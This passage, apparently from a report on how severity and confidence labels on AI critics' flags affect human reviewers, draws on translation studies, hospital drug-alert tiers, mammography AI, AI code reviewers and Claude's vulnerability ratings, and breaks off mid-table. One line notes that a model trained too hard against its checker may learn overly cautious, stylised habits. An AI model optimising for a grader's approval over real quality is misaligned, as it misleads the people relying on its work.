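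Agreement can also rise without AI flags. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave raters clearer instructions, a more detailed tutorial and a scale with steps of five points and a description for each range, such as "needs light proofreading". The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a separate group of raters, showing three translations of the same text side by side reduced the gap from 20.0 to 17.0 and cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. A team that mainly wants consistent scores could try these changes first, because they don't lead every rater to overlook the errors that the same AI misses.

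### Highlights for professional editors

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied people who correct translations instead of scoring them. The study involved 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main editing. They corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, while others saw minor and major highlights from one of three sources:

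- a model trained on human error annotations;
- the translation model's own uncertainty;
- earlier corrections by three other professionals.

The third source labelled text "minor" if two of the three professionals had changed it and "major" if all three had. This measures agreement that something needs fixing, which is closer to confidence than to severity, since all three might correct a trivial spelling mistake. The highlights based on uncertainty have a similar problem, so the same two labels meant different things to different groups of editors.

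The highlights affected Italian and Dutch editors differently. Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. To see whether the highlights prompted extra edits, Sarti and colleagues checked how often editors without highlights had changed the same passages. For the highlights based on earlier corrections, Italian editors who saw them changed 37% of the highlighted text, while those who didn't changed 18% of it. The Dutch figures were 26% and 28%, so these highlights don't seem to have prompted extra edits to the marked text in Dutch.

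Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the difference. With only three editors per language in each group, personal habits could explain it too. Editors varied so much in speed that no type of highlight made them consistently faster.

The highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, for instance by removing a "not". Editors with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than editors without. Yet the overall quality scores of the finished translations differed little between the groups, and most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors. One called them "more of an eye distraction". A team that judged a critic only by overall scores or raters' opinions could therefore miss a gain in catching rare but serious flaws. The researchers didn't vary severity separately, so it is unclear whether labelling some highlights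 "major" contributed to that gain.

### Where minor ends and major begins

Popov and colleagues argue that two severity levels are too few, and had their professional translators use five. On average, the translators marked 0.75 errors per segment at level 5 (the most serious), 0.99 at level 4, 1.25 at level 3, 1.33 at level 2 and 0.33 at level 1. To compare the results with older ones, the researchers counted levels 4 and 5 as major and levels 2 and 3 as minor.

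More than a quarter of the errors were at level 3, next to the boundary between minor and major. The penalty of 11.3 in the earlier table counts them as minor. Counting them as major would raise the penalty by 44%, to 16.3, even though the translations and the errors found would be the same. A critic with a slight bias towards "major" on borderline flaws could shift a formula-based score by a similar amount.

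*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes level 1, the lowest level, as covering "negligible or arguable" errors and leaves them out when converting to the older scheme, which has no such level. A critic with only two labels has to call a trivial flaw "minor" or leave it out. A third label for trivial flaws would let raters skip them without also skipping the small but real ones.

The boundary between minor and major can also move when the instructions change. The guidelines for *Contrastive ESA* reserve "minor" for flaws that don't affect the core message and require raters to mark any invented text as major. WMT (2026) planned to use this kind of annotation for its 2026 evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 errors marked in that evaluation, 49.1% of them major, compared with about a third in the unassisted English-to-German annotations from the 2024 study. The new evaluation covered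 many more languages and different systems, so the rise could reflect worse errors, harder texts or a broader definition of "major". Raters would have to relabel some of the older errors under the new instructions to separate these causes.

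## Graded warnings in hospitals

Ignoring a severe drug warning can harm a patient, which is a more serious risk than the slightly wrong score that may result when a translator ignores a "major" label. Hospitals keep good records of how doctors respond to these warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them interact badly. Each alert flags a single order, and many hospitals sort the alerts into tiers by how dangerous the interaction is, so a tier shows severity rather than confidence. The software relies on lists and rules that people have written, not on AI.

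### One hospital with tiers and one without

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from two American teaching hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts by severity tier. Doctors at that hospital complied with 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other. The figures were 100% and 34% for the most severe alerts, and 29% and 10% for moderately severe ones.

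The 100% compliance rate doesn't measure how persuasive the label was, because the most severe alerts were "hard stops", which the doctor could not get past without giving up one of the two drugs. Perfect compliance is also not always good for patients. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, mention cases in which hard stops kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

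The moderate tier gives a fairer comparison, since doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts, but even there tiering changed more than the label. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) reports that every alert in the untiered design interrupted the doctor, who had to type a reason to override it. The tiered design showed the mildest alerts as a line of text that needed no response, and these made up 77% of alerts in outpatient clinics that used this design.

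Doctors at the tiered hospital therefore probably faced far fewer interruptions. A 2007 slide of the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, gives this as the likely reason for the gap in the moderate tier. People who see many irrelevant alerts get into the habit of dismissing all of them, a problem usually called alert fatigue. If fatigue explains the gap, the benefit came from removing minor warnings, and a "moderate" label on the remaining ones may have added little.

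Doctors at the untiered hospital also accepted the most severe alerts more often than the moderate ones, although the display didn't separate the two. They overrode most alerts at both levels, but accepted 34% of those that experts considered most severe and only 10% of the moderate ones. They may have known which combinations were dangerous, or learned it from the text of the alert, which described the interaction and recommended an action.

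### Keeping the labels but dropping the hard stop

In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own outpatient record system with a commercial one. The old system had three tiers of alerts, with hard stops for the top tier and silent text for the bottom one. The new system also had three tiers, but every alert interrupted the doctor, doctors could override any of them, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label.

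Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, report that alert acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% in the top tier and from 29.3% to 7.5% in the middle tier. Interruptive alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders.

The new system also used a different list of drug pairs, so whole tiers aren't comparable between the two systems. Wright and colleagues therefore give separate figures for the most common pairs in the old system. The table shows combined figures for the 11 pairs that both systems put in the same tier, over six months with each system.

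| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, alerts | 172 | 173 |
| Top tier, accepted | 172 (100%) | 28 (16%) |
| Middle tier, alerts | 2,541 | 5,685 |
| Middle tier, accepted | 682 (27%) | 463 (8%) |

The top tier allows a clean comparison because the same five drug pairs set off almost exactly the same number of alerts whether or not doctors could override them. When they could, they overrode about five in six.

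The results for the middle tier are harder to interpret. The acceptance rate fell by more than two thirds, but the number of accepted alerts fell by only one third, because the new system produced over twice as many alerts for the same pairs. Wright and colleagues could not explain changes of this kind. If the new system repeated some alerts, the rate would have dropped without any change in doctors' decisions.

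In the new system, doctors accepted warnings about top-tier pairs about twice as often as warnings about middle-tier ones. The label may have caused this, but doctors at the untiered hospital in Paterno's study made a similar distinction without one.

Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong tiers was probably the main cause of the decline. They rely on Paterno's figures, which they describe as a change within one system after it introduced tiers, but the figures compare two hospitals. Acceptance can also vary a lot under the same design. It was 46% for middle-tier alerts in the clinics that Paterno described in 2006, against 29% in the Brigham's old system a decade later. The new system differed in other ways that make overriding easier. It showed alerts when the doctor signed the order, after most of the work was done. It also no longer required a reason for overriding an alert, and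 one click could dismiss a whole batch.

In March 2016 the hospital hid the lowest-tier alerts unless a doctor asked to see them. Interruptions from interaction alerts halved, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle one. This suggests that alert fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, though the test was mild. Doctors still saw about 28 medication alerts per 100 orders, down from 35, counting warnings about allergies, doses and so on. They may also have stopped trusting the alerts by then.

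### Newer records of overrides

A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders uses a rule-based prescription review system that requires a different response at each warning level. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 123,914 prescriptions the system flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
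|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise, or document a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise | 96.9% |

The rates follow the effort it took to ignore the flag, so they aren't clear evidence of a strong severity effect. The kind of flaw also mattered greatly. Doctors withheld or changed 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, which are usually easy to correct, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis.

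Severity seems to matter much less where every alert demands the same response. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts. Doctors overrode 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others.

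Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts, excluding hard stops because they wanted to know what prescribers do voluntarily. Tiering alerts did not appear to raise acceptance. Only sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, appeared to do so. The evidence is thin, with only four such studies in the main comparison, but pharmacists can drop irrelevant alerts before anyone else sees them. A team with an AI critic could likewise have one experienced reviewer screen the flags before the other raters see them.

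### Whether the overrides were mistakes

Acceptance is a poor measure of good judgment, because doctors are right to override many alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors were already dealing with the others, or the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. If the same were true at Paterno's untiered hospital, accepting 10% of alerts would be about right overall, though doctors may not have accepted the right ones. In the terms used for AI critics, most of these alerts are closer to nitpicks than to false alarms, because the interaction is real but needs no new action.

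Doctors who override a drug warning often say that they will monitor the patient instead of changing the drug, but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. Raters who are asked to justify dismissing a flag could also give reasons that make their decisions look more careful than they were.

The severity tiers may also be wrong. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, had a panel of experts review the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at one medical center, and the panel lowered the severity of 99. Commercial databases also disagree with each other. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared several using the same 130 prescriptions. One database rated 343 interactions as major (45% of those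 it found), while another rated only 64 as major (5.5%).

A hospital that switched between these two databases could get five times as many "major" warnings with no change in its patients. Doctors who ignore the label may have learned that it means little. Auditing the most frequent flags, as Parke's panel did, would be an easy first check for severity inflation in an AI critic, since a few types of flag probably account for much of what raters see.

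### Alarms with several levels

Related research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms looks at grades that describe how likely the danger is. A designer who wants to miss nothing sets the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of danger, which produces many false alarms. Operators then respond slowly or not at all, especially when fewer than half the alarms are real.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) studied a likelihood alarm display, which shows the operator how probable the event is. A two-level alarm gives a strong signal when the danger is likely and a weak one when it is possible but unlikely, like the "high confidence" label in the earlier example of 100 flags. The operator can respond to the strong signal at once and look into the weak one when there is time.

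Sorkin and colleagues had people perform a tracking task while deciding whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or from noise. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The researchers found that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks, that people used the information in their decisions, and that the displays didn't necessarily add to their mental load. A rater with a queue of flags and a time limit is in a similar position.

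Whether graded alarms work better than a simple alarm depends partly on how the system fails. Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) compared the two designs using automation that tended to raise false alarms and automation that tended to miss events. Grading can help with false alarms, but it can't help with an event that sets off no alarm. Grading is also meant to make people respond less to weak signals, and a few of those signals are real. For this reason, some researchers have worried that graded alarms could make pilots less responsive.

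Operators who can check an alarm against the raw data cope better with false alarms, but checking takes time from their other work. For these operators, a likelihood level is useful mainly for choosing which alarms to check. Confidence scores on flags also seemed most promising for choosing what to check.

### AI marks and categories on medical images

In mammography, a typical AI system marks suspicious areas on the X-ray and scores how suspicious a marked area, or the whole examination, looks. A scored mark is about as close as medicine comes to a critic's flag with a confidence score. Radiologists record their own judgment on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer.

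In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
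|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the most experienced group did better. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, however, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the AI. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led radiologists to trust the system more than they normally would trust one that is wrong 30% of the time.

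*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the mark but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so very experienced readers may be more susceptible than this result suggests. Even so, this is direct evidence that a false flag on a particular spot can sway an inexperienced reader who would otherwise have dismissed that spot.

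Dratsch suggested in a report by the radiologists' society RSNA that showing the probability of each output might make users more critical. The experiment didn't test this, and low scores did little to protect the DeepMind fact-checkers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the suggestion. Trainee radiologists who changed their category after seeing the AI's suspicion level sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

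### The Swedish screening trial

The best clinical results come from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's goal was to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that goal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez,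 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an earlier report on the trial, in which the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

These results support the whole workflow, in which the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them. The first task is a form of routing, although a radiologist still read every examination. The extra cancers could have been detected because of the marks, because second readings were concentrated on the women at highest risk, or because radiologists looked harder when they knew the AI had rated an examination as high-risk. The trial varied all of these together, so it can't isolate the effect of showing a score.

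AI support doesn't always raise detection. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and the average reading time dropped from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists may have been quicker to dismiss whatever the AI rated as harmless. To isolate the score's effect, a trial would have to keep the routing and the marks the same for everyone and hide the score from half of the radiologists.

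## Priority and confidence labels in AI code review

Software teams already use AI critics on a large scale. When a developer proposes a change to a program (a pull request), an AI reviewer reads it and comments on particular lines. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. Each comment is a flag, but its reader is usually responsible for the code and can fix the flaw instead of only judging the work.

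### Codex's two scores

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) shows developers how to build their own code reviewer with Codex, the company's coding agent. The model must give each finding a whole-number priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also gives a verdict on the whole change ("patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect") with a separate confidence score.

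This format separates likelihood from importance. But the example's prompt doesn't define the four priorities, and it asks for a confidence score only for the overall verdict. The confidence score for each finding appears only as a required field in the output. Codex may have learned a meaning for it in training, but a person who reads "Confidence: 0.8" can't tell whether 0.8 is the chance that the bug exists or the chance that it is worth fixing.

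Confidence in the overall verdict can differ from confidence in each finding without contradiction. If three findings are each 80% likely to be real, and independent of each other, the chance that at least one is real is $1 - 0.2^3$, or about 99%. A verdict of "incorrect" with 0.99 confidence would be consistent with three findings at 0.8 if any one of the flaws is enough to make the change incorrect.

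The example's script for GitHub, a code-hosting site, prints both priority and confidence under each comment, but its script for GitLab, a rival site, prints only confidence. A GitLab user might therefore see 0.9 under a typo and 0.6 under a possible data leak, with no label showing that the leak matters more.

On GitHub, OpenAI's hosted reviewer posts only findings with the top two priorities, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Teams that also want it to flag typos in documentation can add the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1". A typo then gets the same label as a serious bug, because the priority also controls what Codex posts. Someone who rates code from several projects would have to learn what P1 means in each.

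### A scale that mixes confidence with importance

Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, which has more than 438,000 installs, gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. By default, it posts only findings that score 80 or more. OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review* reproduces the plugin's instructions, although the current version may differ. Five AI agents look for problems, and then a separate agent scores each problem on roughly the following scale.

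| Score | Is the problem real? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No, or it was there before the change | – |
| 25 | Perhaps, but the agent couldn't verify it | – |
| 50 | Yes, the agent verified it | Possibly a nitpick, or rare in practice |
| 75 | Very likely, after a second check | Very important, or named in the project's guidelines |
| 100 | Definitely | Happens frequently |

The score rises from 0 to 50 mainly with the strength of the evidence, and from 50 to 75 with the importance of the finding, while the wording about whether the finding is real becomes slightly weaker. Such a score can't be calibrated as a probability that the finding is real. If the agent follows the instructions, nearly all findings at 50 are real, and some at 0 are real bugs that the change didn't introduce.

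A misspelled error message that the agent has verified scores 50, while a possible leak of customers' addresses that it couldn't verify scores 25. The plugin drops both but ranks the misspelling higher. If the leak has a 25% chance of being real and would do 100 points of harm, ignoring it does 25 points of harm on average, compared with perhaps 1 for ignoring the misspelling. A verified bug that wipes the order database once a year is hard to score because it is rare (50) but very important (75). The plugin wouldn't post it with either score.

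The cutoff of 80 also excludes findings that exactly fit the description at 75, which is a very likely and very important bug. Unless the agent uses scores between 75 and 100, only findings that score 100 pass.

High confidence cutoffs can discard many correct comments. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, an older tool that checked code against best practices and started with a cutoff of 0.98. In a sample of several hundred results, about 80% of the predictions below the cutoff were correct. Separate cutoffs for each programming language didn't solve the problem, because the model's reliability also varied between practices.

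The plugin's final comment lists the findings without their scores, so developers can't misread a score of 50 as a 50% chance that a finding is correct. Any harm from the scores would come from findings left out of the comment.

Other systems also combine correctness and severity in one score. In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), an AI judge gives correct suggestions 8 to 10 if the problem is major and 3 to 7 if it is minor. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), AI reviewers instead score separately whether a comment is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake and how critical the problem is. They discard comments that do badly on either of the first two scores and rank the rest by the third.

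Paina and colleagues also told the AI judges in their bug-finding study to treat severity and confidence as "independent axes", so a judge could rate a bug critical with only medium confidence. A judge that couldn't decide whether a bug was real had to pick the more likely verdict, mark its confidence "low" and describe the evidence that would have decided it. That description would also be useful to a human rater, who would know what to check when confidence is low.

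### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues, who built Codex's reviewer, value a comment by its expected benefit minus its expected costs. If $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, its value is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

Here $S$ is the harm the team avoids by catching the flaw, which counts only if the comment is right. $V$ is the effort the reader puts into checking the comment, whether it is right or wrong. $F$ is the harm a false alarm does, such as a needless change to good code.

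Suppose the comment about line 14 has an 80% chance of being right, the crash would do 10 points of damage, a check takes 2 points of effort and a false alarm does 5 points of damage. The comment is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 5 points, so the critic should post it.

In general, a comment is worth posting when

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

The right cutoff therefore depends on how serious the flaw is. The table keeps the same costs for checking and for false alarms.

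| Finding | Chance it is real | Cost if missed | Cutoff | Value of comment | Score on plugin's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified misspelling | 100% | 1 | none low enough | −1 | 50 |
| Crash on line 14 | 80% | 10 | 47% | 5 | about 75 |
| Possible address leak | 25% | 100 | 7% | 19.25 | 25 |

The plugin is right to drop the misspelling, but by this calculation it should post the other two. With these point values, a fixed cutoff of 80% would be correct only for flaws that do about 4 points of harm. Different values would change the figures, but a single cutoff would still be too strict for serious flaws or too lenient for trivial ones.

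Trębacz and colleagues don't publish values for the costs, and they call their balance between missed bugs and false alarms an "opinionated guess". In practice they steer the reviewer with instructions. The strictest is to "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues", which would also suppress the possible leak because it isn't certain.

The formula scores each comment separately, so it leaves out the kind of alert fatigue that builds up in hospitals. It also assumes that readers who check a comment judge it correctly. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of close study showed that Codex was right. Comments like these take much longer to check, and a hurried reader would reject them.

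### One checker for training and another for people

The same formula helps explain why Trębacz and colleagues don't want to show people the checker they use in training. When they train a model to write code, automated checks grade its output, and nobody has to read each issue they flag. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. The priority is catching as many mistakes as possible, so an over-sensitive checker is acceptable.

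An AI code reviewer whose comments go to people has to work with incomplete specifications, and each comment takes up someone's time. Developers will ignore or switch off a noisy tool, so OpenAI accepts that its deployed reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. In the formula, removing the penalty for human checking and reducing the penalty for a false alarm to 1 point lowers the cutoff for a 10-point flaw from 47% to 9%.

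False alarms still do harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model optimized too heavily for its checker's approval may learn overly cautious or stylized habits.

Human raters in RLHF fall between the two settings because they check flags by hand, as developers do, but their judgments are also used to train the model. It is therefore unclear from OpenAI's argument how sensitive a critic for raters should be. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI critic, unsuitable for deployment, although it influenced the methods behind the Codex reviewer.

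### Severity without confidence

Many deployed reviewers display only severity and deal with doubtful findings before posting. Anthropic sells a managed service that shares the plugin's name. The documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes a verification step that tests possible bugs against the code's actual behaviour. The findings that survive get one of three labels:

- "Important", for a bug that the developer should fix before merging the change into the program;
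- "Nit", for a minor problem that needn't hold up the change;
- "Pre-existing", for a bug that was already in the program.

The label "pre-existing" describes where a bug came from, not how bad it is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from TrueNAS, a maker of storage software, where an old bug silently wiped a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronized. That bug would score zero on the plugin's scale. In GitHub's view of the changed files, a pre-existing bug gets a grey notice and a nit gets a yellow warning, so someone scanning the colours would look at the nit first. That order makes some sense for a developer deciding whether to merge a change, but much less for a rater judging whether the program works.

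Teams can redefine "Important", limit the number of nits per review or require evidence for certain kinds of claim. Developers who run reviews on their own computers can also choose an effort level, which acts as a confidence cutoff even though they never see a score. Low settings report only the findings the reviewer is most confident in, and high settings also report less certain ones.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, defines its labels by a flaw's consequences. In its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a "critical" flaw is one that will cause an outage or that an attacker can exploit, a "warning" is a measurable regression or concrete risk, and a "suggestion" is an improvement worth considering. One critical finding blocks the change, but a single warning doesn't. Labels defined this way are easier to audit than a label like "major", because an expert can ask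 whether the flaw would have caused an outage.

Such an audit could start with Cloudflare's code-quality reviewer. Over 30 days, the company's specialized AI reviewers labelled about 5% of their findings critical, 40% warnings and 55% suggestions. According to Cloudflare's published counts, the code-quality reviewer labelled 6,460 of its 74,898 findings critical (8.6%), although the company says the security reviewer had the highest share, at 4%. The code-quality reviewer may have found more serious bugs or inflated their severity.

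Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of proposed changes, but this low rate is weak evidence that the labels are right. The total includes changes the system approved, which nobody needed to override, and engineers could also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix".

Some labels don't form a severity scale. CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, labels its comments "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick". Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, treat these as kinds of comment and decline to rank them.

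### Code changes and thumbs-up

Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors made changes after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures show that many developers found the reviewer useful, but they don't measure whether its scores were calibrated or its priorities correct.

The 52.7% figure averages all comments, whatever their confidence score, so it can't be used to judge calibration. A code change is also a poor measure of whether a comment was right. An author may leave a real bug for later, or make a harmless change because that is quicker than proving the comment wrong, especially since Codex often helps with the change. The figure also gives fixing a typo the same weight as fixing a crash.

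Reactions have similar problems. Most readers may not react, and those who do may react before they have checked the finding. Trębacz's first reaction to some correct comments would have been a thumbs-down. Anthropic invites users to give a thumbs-down to any finding that is "wrong or noisy", so a thumbs-down could mean either a false alarm or a nitpick. The company reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure excludes false alarms that engineers ignored.

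The rates at which developers act on comments don't seem to follow severity either. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers acted on 36% to 43% of its AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, and on fewer of those about design. Bugs usually matter more than readability, but comments about all three are specific and easy to act on, whereas fixing a design flaw may require a lot of rewriting.

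This problem grows when a company trains on such a measure. Atlassian used more than 53,000 comments to train a filter that predicts whether the code's author will change the line. The filter could learn to favour easy fixes over serious flaws. Trębacz likewise worries that OpenAI's figures could lead the team to favour what it can measure over the worst cases.

Authors made changes after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, compared with 53% on those that people wrote. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on AI-written code, or people may care less about polishing code they didn't write. Only the first explanation would give raters of AI output a reason to trust the flags less.

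### How developers respond to labels

No controlled comparison of severity or confidence labels on AI review comments seems to have been published. The nearest experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), varied explanations instead. In it, 34 people decided whether to accept nine real code changes, with recommendations from GPT-4o. Each participant saw some recommendations alone, some with review comments, and some with comments and detailed explanations attached to the relevant lines.

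Trust was highest with the full explanations (3.99 on a five-point scale, against 3.41 for the bare recommendation). But people agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw comments without the detailed explanations, perhaps because those explanations prompted more scrutiny. Agreement doesn't show whether people were right, and a flaw in the shuffling spread the code changes unevenly across the three displays.

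Field studies provide far more data but no random assignment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 AI comments on open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included code the developer could apply directly, while long and complex comments were resolved less often. The study didn't test priority labels.

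Codex had the lowest resolution rate even though it posts only high-priority findings on GitHub. This doesn't show that priority labels fail, because serious bugs may take longer to fix and the tools reviewed different projects. The rate also misses advice that developers accepted without marking the comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues found 114 such cases in the 470 discussions they read under unresolved comments.

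Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit's comments in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*. Developers accepted 36.4% of the 31,073 comments that received a reply and rejected 56.3%. Only about one comment in eleven got a reply, and developers may reply more often when they disagree, so the overall rejection rate could be much lower.

Developers rejected 35.8% of comments about functional defects as invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments about maintainability. "Invalid" includes redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as false alarms. If the pattern holds for other critics, the flags that sound most serious may also be the least reliable, and a severity label without a confidence score would draw raters towards them.

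In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers named too many AI comments as a problem, and 53% named comments that were too long or complex. Severity labels could help with the first problem by letting people skip minor comments.

GitHub (2026) added "High", "Medium" and "Low" severity labels to Copilot's comments in May, but a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate their effect. Only users who had opted into a new design saw the labels, and that design also grouped similar comments together. A proper test would show the same findings to two randomly chosen groups, with labels for only one of them. Experts would decide beforehand which findings were real and how serious each was. The test would then show whether labels led people to fix more of the serious bugs, or only to accept more of the findings the AI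 rated as serious.

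## Severity ratings on software vulnerabilities found by Claude

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm. The crash on line 14 would be a vulnerability if any visitor could use it to take the shop's website offline, but an ordinary bug if it only spoiled an internal report. Outsiders rarely check the labels on ordinary bugs, but since April 2026 Anthropic has published figures comparing how its Claude models and human experts rated the severity of the same vulnerabilities. Each rating applies to an individual flag, which Anthropic calls a finding.

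### What severity means for a vulnerability

Severity depends mainly on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines both into a score from 0 to 10. The score depends, for example, on whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs a login, and whether they could read or change data. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, and 7 to 8.9 as high. Anthropic's list of published findings includes a flaw scored 9.8 in the chat program Rocket.Chat, which let attackers gain administrator powers without a valid login.

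In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for nearly every major online service. A specially made video could crash the program, but they did not consider the flaw critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The definition of severity also varies between sources. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as a rating of impact. In AWS's *Severity ratings and CVSS metrics*, the label also expresses urgency, since a critical flaw "requires immediate action" and a low one can wait for regular maintenance. Two experts who agree about what a flaw can do may therefore label it differently if they use different definitions.

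### The April and May figures

Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Security contractors then reviewed 198 of its reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched Claude's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after its programme for securing important software, gave the next figures in May. The model had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Experts had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Most of the assessors worked for six outside security firms, and Anthropic staff handled a small number of cases.

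| Experts' assessment of findings Claude rated high or critical | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

The 62.4% combines two separate rates:

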